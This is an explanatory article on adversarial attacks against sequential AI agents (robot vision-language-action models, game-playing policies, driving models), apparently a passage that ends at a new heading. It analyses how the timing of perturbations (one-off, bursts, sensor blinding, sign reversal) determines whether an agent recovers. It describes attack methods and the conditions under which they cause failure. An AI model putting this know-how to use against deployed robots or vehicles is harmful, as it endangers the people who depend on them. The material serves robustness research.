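# One-off and repeated adversarial perturbations against agents that can recover

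## What does it mean to attack an agent that acts step by step?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a machine-learning system's input to cause an error. In the classic case, the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly now gives the wrong label. The task has only one input and one output, so the wrong label is the whole failure.

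A robot arm putting a bowl on a plate makes hundreds of small decisions, and a slight error in one of them hardly matters if the bowl still ends up on the plate. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes attacks on classifiers, which succeed if they cause any wrong classification, from attacks on agents, which are judged by how much they reduce the agent's reward. A wrong action partway through a task may have no effect on the outcome or may make the whole task fail, depending on when it occurs and what the agent can still do afterwards.

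### The loop of perception and action

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) breaks "put the bowl on the plate" into reaching, grasping, lifting, transporting, aligning and releasing. At every moment, the world is in some *state*, which includes the angle of each joint, the positions of the bowl and the plate, and whether the gripper is open or closed. The agent can't access the state directly, but receives an *observation*, typically one or two camera images and some joint readings. The gripper may well hide half the bowl from the camera. A *policy*, usually a neural network, maps the observation to an *action*, here a small motion of the arm. The action changes the state, the new state produces a new observation, and the loop repeats.

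In the notation of a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, each turn of the loop goes from the state sₜ to the observation xₜ, then to the action aₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward, adds a numerical reward after each action. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the whole attempt, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the arm, the reward could be 1 when the bowl comes to rest on the plate and 0 at every other step. In a video game, the reward is normally the score.

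An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the first step to success, failure or the step limit. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of 220, 280, 300 and 520 steps for the four task groups of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. At 20 steps a second, the control rate in *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), these limits allow 11 to 26 seconds of movement. The *task success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task. Success in benchmarks of this sort depends on the final physical state, so an arm that fumbles and then places a bowl correctly scores the same as one that never fumbles.

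Control of this kind is *closed-loop*, meaning that each action changes what the agent observes next, and the next action depends on that observation. The agent can therefore see the result of a mistake and correct it, but a wrong action also moves the arm or the bowl, and every later decision starts from their new position. A classifier can neither correct a mistake this way nor carry it forward, because its label for one photograph does not alter the next photograph.

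Most recent experiments concern *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor actions. Many of these policies predict an *action chunk*, several future actions from a single observation, and the robot carries them out before the policy receives another image. The chunks in *Beyond Patch Removal* are eight steps long, so the arm moves for 0.4 seconds between images.

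### Three places to interfere

An attacker can change the observation. The bowl stays where it is, but the policy receives a slightly different image, x′ₜ = xₜ + δₜ, where xₜ is the original image and δₜ is the perturbation at step t. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025), a survey of agents that find their way through unfamiliar surroundings, describes how the altered image leads to a different command, which can take the agent off its route.

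An attacker can instead change the action. The policy outputs the right motion, but the arm carries out a slightly different one. Schott and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that selects a steering angle α but steers at α + ε.

The remaining target is the environment. For example, someone shoves the bowl, or the table becomes more slippery than the one the policy trained on. The effect of a change depends on when it happens within a step. If the bowl moves after the policy has output a motion but before the arm carries it out, the motion was planned for the bowl's old position. If the bowl moves after the arm has finished but before the next image, the agent sees the bowl in its new place and can plan from there. Schott and colleagues therefore treat these as two separate kinds of attack.

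They also distinguish perturbed observations from changed dynamics, which matters for recovery. A perturbed observation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the decision at that step. The real bowl has not moved, so if the policy outputs the same motion anyway, the attack has no effect. A change to the dynamics (Schott and colleagues include altered actions here) directly affects the next state, and through it the rest of the episode, even if the change lasts a single step. An attacker who works through the camera therefore has to change the policy's decision first, though this can be easy with an undefended network. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) plotted which action a game-playing network preferred as its input image moved in an adversarial direction, and very small movements were enough to change the preferred action drastically.

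### How much, and how often

Two separate limits constrain an attacker. The *per-step limit* caps the distance between the true and the perturbed input at each step, ‖x′ₜ − xₜ‖ ≤ ε. The changes it allows depend on how distance is measured. If the bound applies to the largest change in any one pixel, the attacker may alter the whole image, but only faintly. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used a bound of this type, 4/255 per pixel, or four of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and the robot's success rate fell to nearly 0% in some groups of tasks. If the bound applies to the sum of all changes, the attacker can change a few pixels a great deal. Patches, which can disturb many steps at once, are often limited only in area and may have any content. In the experiments of Wu, Guo and colleagues, they could cover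 up to 5% of the image.

The *temporal budget* limits how many steps of the episode, or what share of them, the attacker may perturb. Lin and colleagues give each step a switch bₜ, which is 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 if not, and require the switches to sum to at most Γ. Without that cap, an episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ schedules, or choices of which steps to perturb. For 220 steps that number has 67 digits, so it is infeasible to find the best schedule by trying them all.

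The two limits are independent. When a study describes a perturbation as imperceptible, the word refers only to ε, and the same attack may have an unlimited temporal budget and alter every image the agent receives.

Two attacks with the same budget can perturb the same number of steps at very different points in an episode. The following patterns recur in the literature, illustrated with made-up numbers for an episode of 220 steps.

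| Pattern | Steps that the attacker perturbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | A single step | 1 step |
| Every Nth step | Steps at a fixed interval | 22 steps, if N is 10 |
| Randomly timed | Steps drawn by chance, whatever the agent is doing | About 22 steps, if each has a 10% chance |
| Strategically timed | Only steps that the attacker judges to be decisive | Up to the budget, say 22 steps |
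| Burst | Consecutive steps, for part of the episode | 22 steps in a row |
| Every step | The whole episode | 220 steps |

Four of these rows have the same budget, a tenth of the episode. An attack on every tenth step leaves the arm nine clean steps after each hit, while the burst leaves it none for about a second and then 198 in a row (fewer if the burst comes late). Random timing mostly resembles the evenly spaced attack, but by chance it also hits two neighbouring steps about twice per episode. Strategic timing relies on some steps mattering more than others. In the video game Pong, as Lin and colleagues illustrate, a perturbed frame does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle but can lose the point when the ball is close. The last two rows are both *sustained attacks*, the general name for perturbations on consecutive steps, whether for part or all of an episode.

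### Two meanings of "success rate"

In this literature, "a success rate of 40%" could describe either the agent or the attacker. The *task success rate* measures how often the agent completes its task and has a settled meaning, but studies differ in what they count as a success for the attacker when they report an *attack success rate*.

The most common definition of attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes that fail, or one minus the task success rate under attack. Wang and colleagues define it this way in their work on patches, and *When Alignment Fails* (2025), which tested several kinds of attack on one VLA, also treats its failure rate as an attack success rate. But robots also fail when there is no attacker, so this rate can include failures that the attack didn't cause. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates without an attack. OpenVLA,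 an open-source VLA, had an "attack success rate" of 23.5% on LIBERO with no attack, and 46.3% on the group with the longest tasks. With a harmless patch in view, the average rose to 39.5%. One of the attacks used for comparison averaged 42.3%, only 2.8 points more than the harmless patch. On the longest tasks, that attack scored 60%, which was lower than the harmless patch's 67%.

*SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of small edits to the robot's instruction, measures the drop in task success from clean to attacked runs, which excludes failures that would have happened anyway. In Puthumanaillam and colleagues' experiments, an attack succeeds only if the robot fails the real task and also brings about a particular wrong outcome chosen by the attacker. Wang and colleagues report the plain failure rate and a second score that also gives partial credit for delay. If the arm needs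 100 steps to put a bowl on a plate undisturbed and 160 under attack, with a limit of 220, the task still succeeds but the attack scores about 0.5. One of their attacks scored 33.4% by failures alone and 67.6% with delay included.

Suppose a robot places the bowl in 80 of 100 clean episodes and 50 of 100 attacked ones. The attack success rate is 50% by the first definition, which counts failures under attack. It is 30 percentage points by the second, which measures the drop from clean performance. The third counts only episodes where the robot does what the attacker intended, so if the attacker wanted the bowl on the stove and the robot dropped it in every failed episode, the rate is 0%.

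From here on, *task success rate* means the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task, so a lower rate means a more harmful attack. Each *attack success rate* comes with its definition. Games often have no single task to complete, so the measure for them is the return.

### The first attacks on every frame

Research on such attacks grew out of work on misclassified images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) described their study as the first of adversarial examples against a trained reinforcement-learning agent; an earlier report had looked at interference with training. For each of four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), they trained policies with three learning algorithms, then applied an existing image attack to the frames the policies received. The attack computes, for each pixel, whether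 brightening or darkening it would do more to push the network away from its preferred action, and shifts the pixel slightly in that direction.

In many cases, a shift of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the perturbed frame in that format would erase the perturbation. The result shows how sensitive these networks were rather than what an attacker with a printed sticker could do. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and those from DQN, the oldest of the three, were the most vulnerable. The attack often worked, though less strongly, when Huang and colleagues computed it on a different policy from the one they attacked. The experiments were small by present standards, with at most three policies for each game and algorithm and each average taken over ten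 episodes.

This attack used the simplest possible timing. It perturbed every observation and computed each perturbation independently. In the same year, Lin and colleagues named it the "uniform attack" and called it preliminary, partly because an attacker who interferes at every step is easier to detect. Wu and colleagues observe in *Beyond Patch Removal* that evaluations of VLAs still mostly keep the perturbation in place throughout. Such a test measures the total harm of hundreds of perturbations, so the agent's score can fall by half even if no single perturbed frame would have lowered it on its own.

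## Why can an agent recover from a single perturbation?

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show how a mistake can fade. Let x be an agent's error, for example the sideways distance between a gripper and the bowl it should grasp, and let u be the agent's correction. From one step to the next, the error changes as

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t).

Without correction, the error x grows by 10% per step. The agent observes the error and applies the correction u = −0.3x, so a step without interference gives x(t+1) = 0.8x(t). The episode fails if the error reaches 3.

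Now suppose the error is 0 and an attacker pushes it to 1, once.

| Steps after the push | Error with correction | Error without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 2.59 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 3.14 (failed) |

With correction, the error halves about every three steps and never comes near the limit. The same push makes the episode fail at step 12 if the agent doesn't respond.

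An attacker who alters the camera reading has less influence in this example. If the reading is wrong by δ for one step, the agent corrects for an error that isn't there, and the real error moves by only 0.3δ. Pushing the error from 0 to 1 takes a false reading of about 3.3, and causing failure in one step takes a false reading of 10. A real policy may respond far more strongly than the agent in this example, because the game-playing networks described earlier changed their preferred action drastically after very small changes to the image.

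The margin matters as well. If the error already stands at 2.5 when the push of 1 arrives, the next value is 0.8 × 2.5 + 1 = 3, and the episode fails. (A second push that lands before the first has faded uses up the margin in a similar way, which is the subject of the next section.)

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a general form of this property. It compares two runs of the same system, one of them pushed, and requires the gap between them after t steps to stay below C·ρᵗ times the size of the push, where C is at least 1 and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The example has C = 1 and ρ = 0.8. A larger C allows the gap to widen before it closes, so with C = 4 a push of 1 could grow past the limit of 3 before fading. A system can have this property by itself (*open-loop* stability) or, like the example, only while a policy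 is correcting it (*closed-loop* stability).

### The exact cost of one wrong action

Expected return is a more useful measure for a robot arm, which has no single error to track like this and whose distance from the planned path isn't what counts in the end. In reinforcement learning, the *value* Vₜ(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s at step t if it follows its own policy until the end. The *action value* Qₜ(s, a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and then goes back to its policy. The *advantage* of the action is the difference Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s).

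If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, Vₜ(s) is the probability that the agent, once interference has stopped, completes the task from state s in the remaining steps. This probability is the agent's *recoverability* from s.

A one-off attack makes the agent take some action a′ in state s instead of its own choice. Nothing has changed before step t, and from step t+1 onwards the agent follows its own policy again. The expected cost is therefore

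Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, a′).

Both terms refer to the agent's own policy, including its faults. Q already includes the effect of whatever the agent later does to repair the damage, so there is no separate discount for recovery.

As a hypothetical example, a robot arm that has just started reaching for the bowl might have a 90% chance of success, and a small nudge to the left might lower it to 89%. Just before the arm sets the bowl down, the chance might be 95%, but opening the gripper too soon might lower it to 30%. A perturbation can even raise the chance of success, if the agent was about to make a mistake and the attacker happens to prevent it.

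The effect of a single perturbation also depends on what the return measures. In the one-variable example, a push of 1 doesn't lower the return if the return penalizes only failure. If the return subtracts the size of the error at every step, the push lowers it by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which approaches 5 in a long episode.

The formula is a special case of the *performance difference lemma* from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which is about improving policies, not attacking them. The lemma compares any two policies that start from the same states. It applies here because an agent under attack behaves like a second policy. The original version covers endless episodes with discounted rewards. For episodes of fixed length, *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives the result as a plain sum over steps, with a short proof.

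Take an attacked episode of L steps, with reward rₜ at step t and a value of zero after the last step. For each step, write down

rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ)

and add up all L of these expressions. Every value between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so what is left is the attacked return minus V₀(s₀), the return that the agent would have expected without an attack. On average, rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) equals Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ), so each expression is on average the advantage of the action taken. At steps that the attacker leaves alone, the agent acts by its own policy, whose average advantage over itself is zero. Only the attacked steps remain:

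expected loss = Σ E[Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, a′ₜ)], summed over the attacked steps t.

When only one step is attacked, the sum has one term, and sₜ is a state the agent reaches in a normal run. When many steps are attacked, the later terms involve states that earlier perturbations helped produce, where the same wrong action may do much more harm.

The formula is exact for the average over episodes, provided that the state s contains everything that affects the future. This includes the actions not yet executed in the current chunk if the policy works in action chunks, and the policy's memory if it keeps a memory of past images. A false image may leave the present action unchanged but still do harm five steps later through memory, and a calculation that left memory out of s would miss this harm.

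### From quadratic to linear growth

The same reasoning lies behind a well-known result on *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. The copy is never perfect, so the policy makes small mistakes even without an attacker. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) examines how much these mistakes add to the total penalty over an episode of T steps, where the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1.

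If the copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its extra cost over an episode of T steps can be as large as T²ε. At each step, the copy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, for which it has no training, and it may then incur the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the episode length.

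The second bound that Ross and colleagues prove is uTε, which grows only linearly with T. The constant u measures recoverability as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the *expert* takes over immediately afterwards. To prove the bound, they let the copy control the first part of the episode and the expert the rest, then move the handover later one step at a time. Each move adds at most u, and only if the copy and the expert disagree at that step.

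For an episode of 220 steps with ε = 0.001, the first bound is 48.4. With u = 5, the second is 1.1. If the episode is twice as long, the first bound rises to 193.6 and the second to 2.2.

In the one-variable example, u = 5 fits if the penalty at each step is the size of the error, capped at 1. The push of 1 then adds about 5 to the total penalty however long the episode lasts, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Ross and colleagues give the same kind of formula for systems in which the influence of the past decays exponentially. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be close to T, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

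The linear bound requires both a small u and that ε be the error rate in the states the *copy* visits, including those it reaches through its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, a training method that runs the current copy, collects the action the expert would have taken in each state visited, adds these actions to the training data and trains again.

A small u means that an expert could rescue the episode after any single wrong action. The drop in value V − Q from an actual attack, however, depends on what the agent itself would do next, and an agent trained only on clean demonstrations may act quite differently from the expert.

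### When the policy has the wrong correction

Simchowitz and colleagues show how badly this can go when actions are continuous, as they are for robots. The bounds of Ross and colleagues depend on ε, the rate at which the copy disagrees with the expert, and any action that doesn't match the expert's exactly counts as a disagreement. Steering at 10.01 degrees when the expert steers at 10 is therefore an error. With more training data, the copy can get closer to the expert but will still practically never match it exactly, so ε stays at 1 and the bounds are useless. One would still hope that small differences do little harm in a system where disturbances fade.

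Their Theorem 1 shows that this does not hold in general. They construct a family of problems in which disturbances fade exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. The expert is smooth and predictable, and its actions are easy to learn from demonstrations. Yet for any learning method that produces a "simple" policy, the family contains at least one problem where the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows as 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. A "simple" policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. The factor is about 130 after 100 steps and would be about 46,000 after 220, although it stops growing at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

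A one-variable system described by Simchowitz and colleagues shows the difficulty. Each step multiplies the error by a factor whose size is known but whose sign is not. If the factor is +1.1, as in the example at the start of this section, the correction u = −0.3x works. If it is −1.1, the same correction makes the multiplier −1.4. A push of 1 then leads to errors of −1.4, 1.96, −2.74 and 3.84, so the episode fails at the third or fourth step, depending on whether the limit is 3 on both sides or lower on one. No fixed multiple of x is safe for both signs, because the two multipliers are 2.2 apart and at least one of them has a size of 1.1 or more. Demonstrations in which the error stays at zero look identical in the two systems, so the learner can't tell from them which system it is in.

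The full construction has more dimensions, and each of its systems would settle if the learner did nothing. But a learner that did nothing would imitate the expert poorly, because the expert acts. Copying the expert in the directions that the demonstrations cover cancels the coupling that kept one of the systems stable. The learner has to guess what to do in the remaining direction, and any choice makes one of the two systems unstable.

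Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the construction. As training went on, plain imitation became more accurate on held-out expert data, but its error during execution increased. Random motor commands did better than every learned policy, because the system settles on its own unless it is steered consistently in the wrong direction. Policies that generate actions with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it, did better than plain imitation. Executing actions in chunks helped further and avoided the exponential growth in error.

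The initial deviation comes from the learner's own small inaccuracy, not an attacker, but a push in the uncovered direction should grow in the same way, since the dynamics don't depend on where a deviation came from. Theorem 1 shows that bad cases exist but not how often real robots face them, and its proof doesn't cover policies that work in action chunks, as many VLAs do. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilizes the system and its demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, for instance because of noise in its actions. For systems that are unstable without control, they show that with demonstrations alone, the error can grow as 2ᴴ for any learning method and any type of policy, given enough dimensions.

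### What recovery depends on

An agent recovers from a perturbation if it can see the resulting error, the state is reversible, its policy has a suitable response in that state, and enough steps remain. In the one-variable example, any of these conditions can fail.

If the camera keeps showing an error of 0 after the push, the agent applies no correction and the episode fails after 12 steps. A delay also lets the error grow, but its effect is milder. If the agent looks only every eight steps, an error of 1 grows to 2.14 before it responds, and an error of 1.4 reaches the limit of 3. Chunks helped in the simulation above because that system settled without control, but this one doesn't.

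An agent can lose the ability to recover well before it visibly fails. Suppose the motor can correct the error by at most 0.2 per step. An error of 1.9 still shrinks, to 1.89, but an error of 2.1 grows to 2.11 even with the motor at its limit, and it keeps growing from there. The episode counts as failed only when the error reaches 3, but the agent can no longer recover once the error passes 2. Similarly, once a bowl has rolled out of the arm's reach, no sequence of motions will bring it back, even though nothing has broken.

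The preceding theory concerns an agent that lacks the right response to an error. The agent observes an error of 1, which is reversible, but its policy pushes the wrong way because its training never included that situation.

The simplest limit on recovery is time. If the task requires an error below 0.1 at the end, the agent needs 11 unperturbed steps to recover from a push of 1. In an episode of 220 steps, it can recover from a push at step 100 but not from one at step 215, because the five remaining steps can only reduce the error to 0.33.

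In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack agents that follow written directions through buildings. They list the agent's "inherent capacity for policy self-correction" among the difficulties. Their attack perturbs every frame, and it succeeded in 49.7% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model. An attack succeeds if the agent completes a route with clean images but fails it with perturbed ones. These figures don't measure the effect of a single perturbed frame.

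### Does feedback protect a driving model?

One could try to measure the benefit of feedback by attacking the same model with and without it. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to allow this comparison. It tests Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two NVIDIA driving models that write out a short piece of reasoning and predict a path for the car. The attack garbles the text that accompanies the camera images with changed capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, but leaves the images unchanged.

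In the open-loop test, the model predicts a path for a recorded scene, but no car follows the path. In the closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the predicted path, and the model then receives the new view.

| | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 195 recorded samples | 50 simulated clips |
| Garbled text | Best of up to 100 attempts | One random version at every step |
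| Attacker succeeds if | The predicted path gains over 1 m of average error | The car gains over 0.5 m of error for four steps in a row |
| Attack success rate on the path, Alpamayo 1 | 33.6% | 72% |
| Attack success rate on the path, Alpamayo 1.5 | 11.5% | 48% |

With feedback, the attack success rate on the path doubles for one model and quadruples for the other, but this increase can't be attributed to feedback alone because the two tests differ in nearly everything else too. The open-loop attacker can search for the most harmful of 100 versions, which raises its rate. The closed-loop attacker can't do this, but it interferes at every step and needs only half the deviation to succeed. With a threshold of 1 m, the closed-loop rates fall to 58% and 34%. These are still higher than the open-loop rates, but they come from a sustained attack and measure where the car went rather than what the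 model predicted.

In the main text, attacks on the models' reasoning show the opposite pattern, with lower success rates in closed loop than in open loop. These attacks succeed when they shift the meaning of the written reasoning far enough from what the model writes when the text is clean. The open-loop rates are 77–89% for Alpamayo 1 and 42–63% for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the reasoning the attack targets, and the closed-loop rates are 48–62% and 40–44%. However, the appendix gives closed-loop rates of 78–90% and 76–82% at what it describes as the default setting, which would mean no drop for Alpamayo 1 and a clear rise for Alpamayo 1.5. The drop in the main text cannot be confidently credited to feedback, because the two sets of figures conflict and, whichever is right, the comparison has the same flaws as the one for the path.

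In the closed-loop runs, requiring the extra deviation to last for 11 consecutive steps instead of four lowers the success rates for path deviation only slightly, from 72% to 68% and from 48% to 40%. Most of the cars that left their path therefore stayed off it for some time, while the garbled text kept arriving. Teymoorianfard and colleagues garbled the text at every step, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of feedback on a single perturbation. That would require garbling the text at one step of a simulated drive and leaving the rest clean.

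## Why are perturbations on consecutive steps more dangerous?

In the one-variable example, the agent's correction multiplies the error by 0.8 at every step, so a push of 1 shrinks to 0.11 after ten steps. The effect of another push depends on how much of the earlier error remains when it arrives.

### Errors that build up faster than they fade

Suppose the attacker has five pushes of size 1 and the episode fails, as before, when the error reaches 3.

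| Timing and sign | Error right after each push |
|---|---|
| Five steps in a row | 1.00, 1.80, 2.44, 2.95, 3.36 (failed) |
| Every second step | 1.00, 1.64, 2.05, 2.31, 2.48 |
| Every tenth step | 1.00, 1.11, 1.12, 1.12, 1.12 |
| Five steps in a row, alternating sign | 1.00, −0.20, 0.84, −0.33, 0.74 |

Pushes of the same sign on every kth step build up to 1/(1 − 0.8ᵏ). This is 5 for consecutive pushes, 2.78 for every second step and 1.12 for every tenth. An attacker who pushes on every second step of a 220-step episode therefore never reaches 3, even with 110 pushes, while five consecutive pushes are enough to reach it.

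How close together the pushes must be to cause failure depends on how quickly the agent recovers and how much error it can tolerate. If its correction multiplied the error by 0.97 instead of 0.8, pushes ten steps apart would build up toward an error of 3.81, and the sixth would end the episode. With the original factor of 0.8 but a failure line at 2, pushes on every second step would cross the line at the third push.

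Repetition also lets the attacker use smaller perturbations. A push of size d repeated at every step builds up to an error of 5d, so any repeated push above 0.6 eventually causes failure, whereas a single push has to be 3. A repeated push of 0.7 causes failure in nine steps. Likewise, a single false sensor reading has to be off by 10 to cause failure, but readings that are off by 2.5 in the same direction at every step cause it in eight. An attacker with a low per-step limit can therefore compensate by attacking for more steps, unless the limit is too low. With pushes of 0.5, the error never passes 2.5, which is below the 3 needed for failure, however long the attack lasts.

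### Pushes that cancel and pushes that resonate

The alternating pushes in the table are as large and as frequent as those that ended the episode, but they mostly cancel out. The error ends up alternating between about 0.56 and −0.56, because 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.56. If the attacker chooses each sign by a coin toss, the typical error falls between these two cases, with a long-run standard deviation of 1.67.

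If the agent overcorrects, however, alternating pushes can do more harm than constant ones. Suppose u = −1.9x instead of −0.3x. The error is then multiplied by −0.8 at each step, so it shrinks as fast as before but changes sign every time. Under constant pushes, the error now settles near 0.56, while alternating pushes build it up to 5. This is *resonance*, the effect that makes a swing go higher when someone pushes it in time with its motion.

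A sustained attack can waste most of its budget if its steps are not coordinated. The earliest attacks on game-playing agents treated every frame separately, regardless of whether the new action would add to the previous error or reverse it.

### When the sensor hides the error

An attacker can also let an existing error grow by stopping the agent from correcting it. As in the previous section, a sensor stuck at 0 for twelve consecutive steps lets an error of 1 grow to 1.1¹² = 3.14, which ends the episode. If a clean step follows each of those twelve steps, the error shrinks to 0.22 instead, because each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

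Twelve blinded and twelve clean steps multiply the error by 0.22 in any order, if the episode lasts that long. If the blinded steps come first, the error reaches 3.14 before the agent gets its first clean reading. If the clean steps come first, the error falls to 0.07 and then rises only to 0.22.

The share of blinded steps that the agent can tolerate in the long run follows from the same multiplication. If a share p of the steps is blinded, the error changes by an average factor per step of

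1.1ᵖ × 0.8¹⁻ᵖ.

Setting this to 1 and taking logarithms gives

p = −ln 0.8 / (ln 1.1 − ln 0.8) = 0.223 / 0.318 ≈ 0.70.

The error shrinks over time if fewer than about 70% of steps are blinded, and grows if more are. With seven blinded steps in every ten, the error is multiplied by 0.998 per cycle, so it barely shrinks.

Blinding the agent for 12 consecutive steps ends the episode if the error is 1 when the burst starts, even though 12 steps are 5.5% of a 220-step episode, far below the break-even share. If the error starts at 0.1, the burst has to last 36 steps to end the episode. If the error is exactly 0, the burst does no harm because there is nothing to correct. An attacker who can only hide errors therefore has to wait for one or cause one by other means.

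An attacker can do more damage by reversing the sign of the reading than by hiding the error. The agent then pushes the wrong way, and the multiplier becomes 1.4. An error of 1 passes the failure line after four steps, and the break-even share falls to about 40%. Both attacks need larger perturbations as the error grows, so a per-step limit may rule them out before the episode fails.

### How much interruption a controller can tolerate

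Control engineers have worked out this balance for systems that send their sensor readings and commands over a network. A *denial-of-service attack* on such a system blocks the messages without falsifying them. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, derived how much blocking a linear system can tolerate if the attacker may choose any pattern within two limits, one on how often interruptions begin and one on how long they last in total. For any stretch of time from τ to t, they require

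number of interruptions that begin ≤ η + (t − τ)/τ_D,

total interrupted time ≤ κ + (t − τ)/T.

Over long periods, interruptions may therefore begin once every τ_D seconds on average and take up a share 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ are allowances for bursts, during which the attacker may exceed these averages. The system remains stable if

Δ*/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂).

Here ω₁ is the guaranteed rate at which the size of the state (in a suitable measure) decays while communication works, and ω₂ is an upper bound on the rate at which it grows during an interruption. Δ* is the longest wait between attempts to communicate during an interruption.

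The right-hand side is the break-even share again. With the one-variable example's rates of 0.223 for decay and 0.095 for growth, ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂) is 0.70. The term Δ*/τ_D accounts for the delay between the network's return and the controller's next attempt to communicate. If an interruption ends just after a failed attempt, the next attempt may come up to Δ* later. Ten one-second interruptions can therefore block communication for longer than a single ten-second interruption, so in this respect scattered attacks are more harmful.

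Bursts enter elsewhere. The condition contains neither η nor κ, and the theorem holds for any finite values of them. They appear in the bound on how large the state can become in the meantime, which contains the factor

exp(κ*(ω₁ + ω₂)/2), where κ* = κ + (1 + η)Δ*.

The bound grows exponentially with the burst allowance. In the one-variable example, each additional blinded step the allowance permits multiplies the bound by 1.1/0.8 = 1.375.

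A system can therefore satisfy the condition and still cross a failure line. De Persis and Tesi's limits imply that no interruption lasts longer than κT/(T − 1). With an average share of 10% (T = 10) and an allowance of κ = 12 steps, an interruption can last 13 whole steps, during which an error of 1 in the one-variable example grows to 3.45. Stability in this sense guarantees that the error stays bounded and fades once disturbances stop, but by then the episode has already failed, as when a robot has knocked the bowl off the table.

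De Persis and Tesi describe the same trade-off for an attacker who may block M out of every N messages. For a system whose break-even share is 20%, blocking 1 of every 5 messages and 20 of every 100 are equivalent for stability. But the larger window allows more blocked messages in a row and potentially a larger overshoot.

De Persis and Tesi also analyzed an unstable system with two state variables. Their theory guaranteed stability with a standard controller if attacks interrupted it up to about 3% of the time, and with a different controller up to about 10%. In a simulation, the system with the second controller withstood a randomly generated attack that interrupted it about 42% of the time. They attribute the gap to conservative bounds and to the generality of the attacks the theory allows for. Because the simulated attack was random, the simulation is weak evidence of how the system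 would fare under the worst pattern of interruptions taking up the same share of time.

The danger of long interruptions also depends on outside disturbances. De Persis and Tesi show that, without disturbances, the example system still settles under interruptions that grow longer without limit, provided that their share of the time stays low enough. By the time the long interruptions come, the state is so close to its target that there is hardly any error for them to magnify. Disturbances keep adding new errors, and no choice of communication times can then protect an unstable system from interruptions of unlimited length.

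During an interruption in their model, the actuator keeps applying the last command it received, whereas the blinded agent in the one-variable example applies no correction. Repeating the last command isn't necessarily safer than applying none. If the agent responds to an error of 1 with u = −0.3 and then receives nothing for eleven steps, the repeated command pushes the error past zero to −3.28.

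The average is even less informative for nonlinear systems. *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2014) points out that an uncontrolled nonlinear system can diverge to infinity within a finite time. Information has to get through before then, however much of the time the network worked earlier. The limits also have a version suited to agents that act in discrete steps. *Resilient Control under Quantization and Denial-of-Service* (2021) counts how many sending times an attacker blocks and how often the blocking starts anew. Twelve blocked messages count as one onset if they are consecutive and as twelve if they are isolated.

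These results depend on known rates of growth and decay. Those rates aren't given for a neural network controlling a robot arm, and an attacker may falsify information rather than block it. The calculation still shows why the percentage of attacked steps alone is not enough to describe a sustained attack.

### The attacker as a second agent

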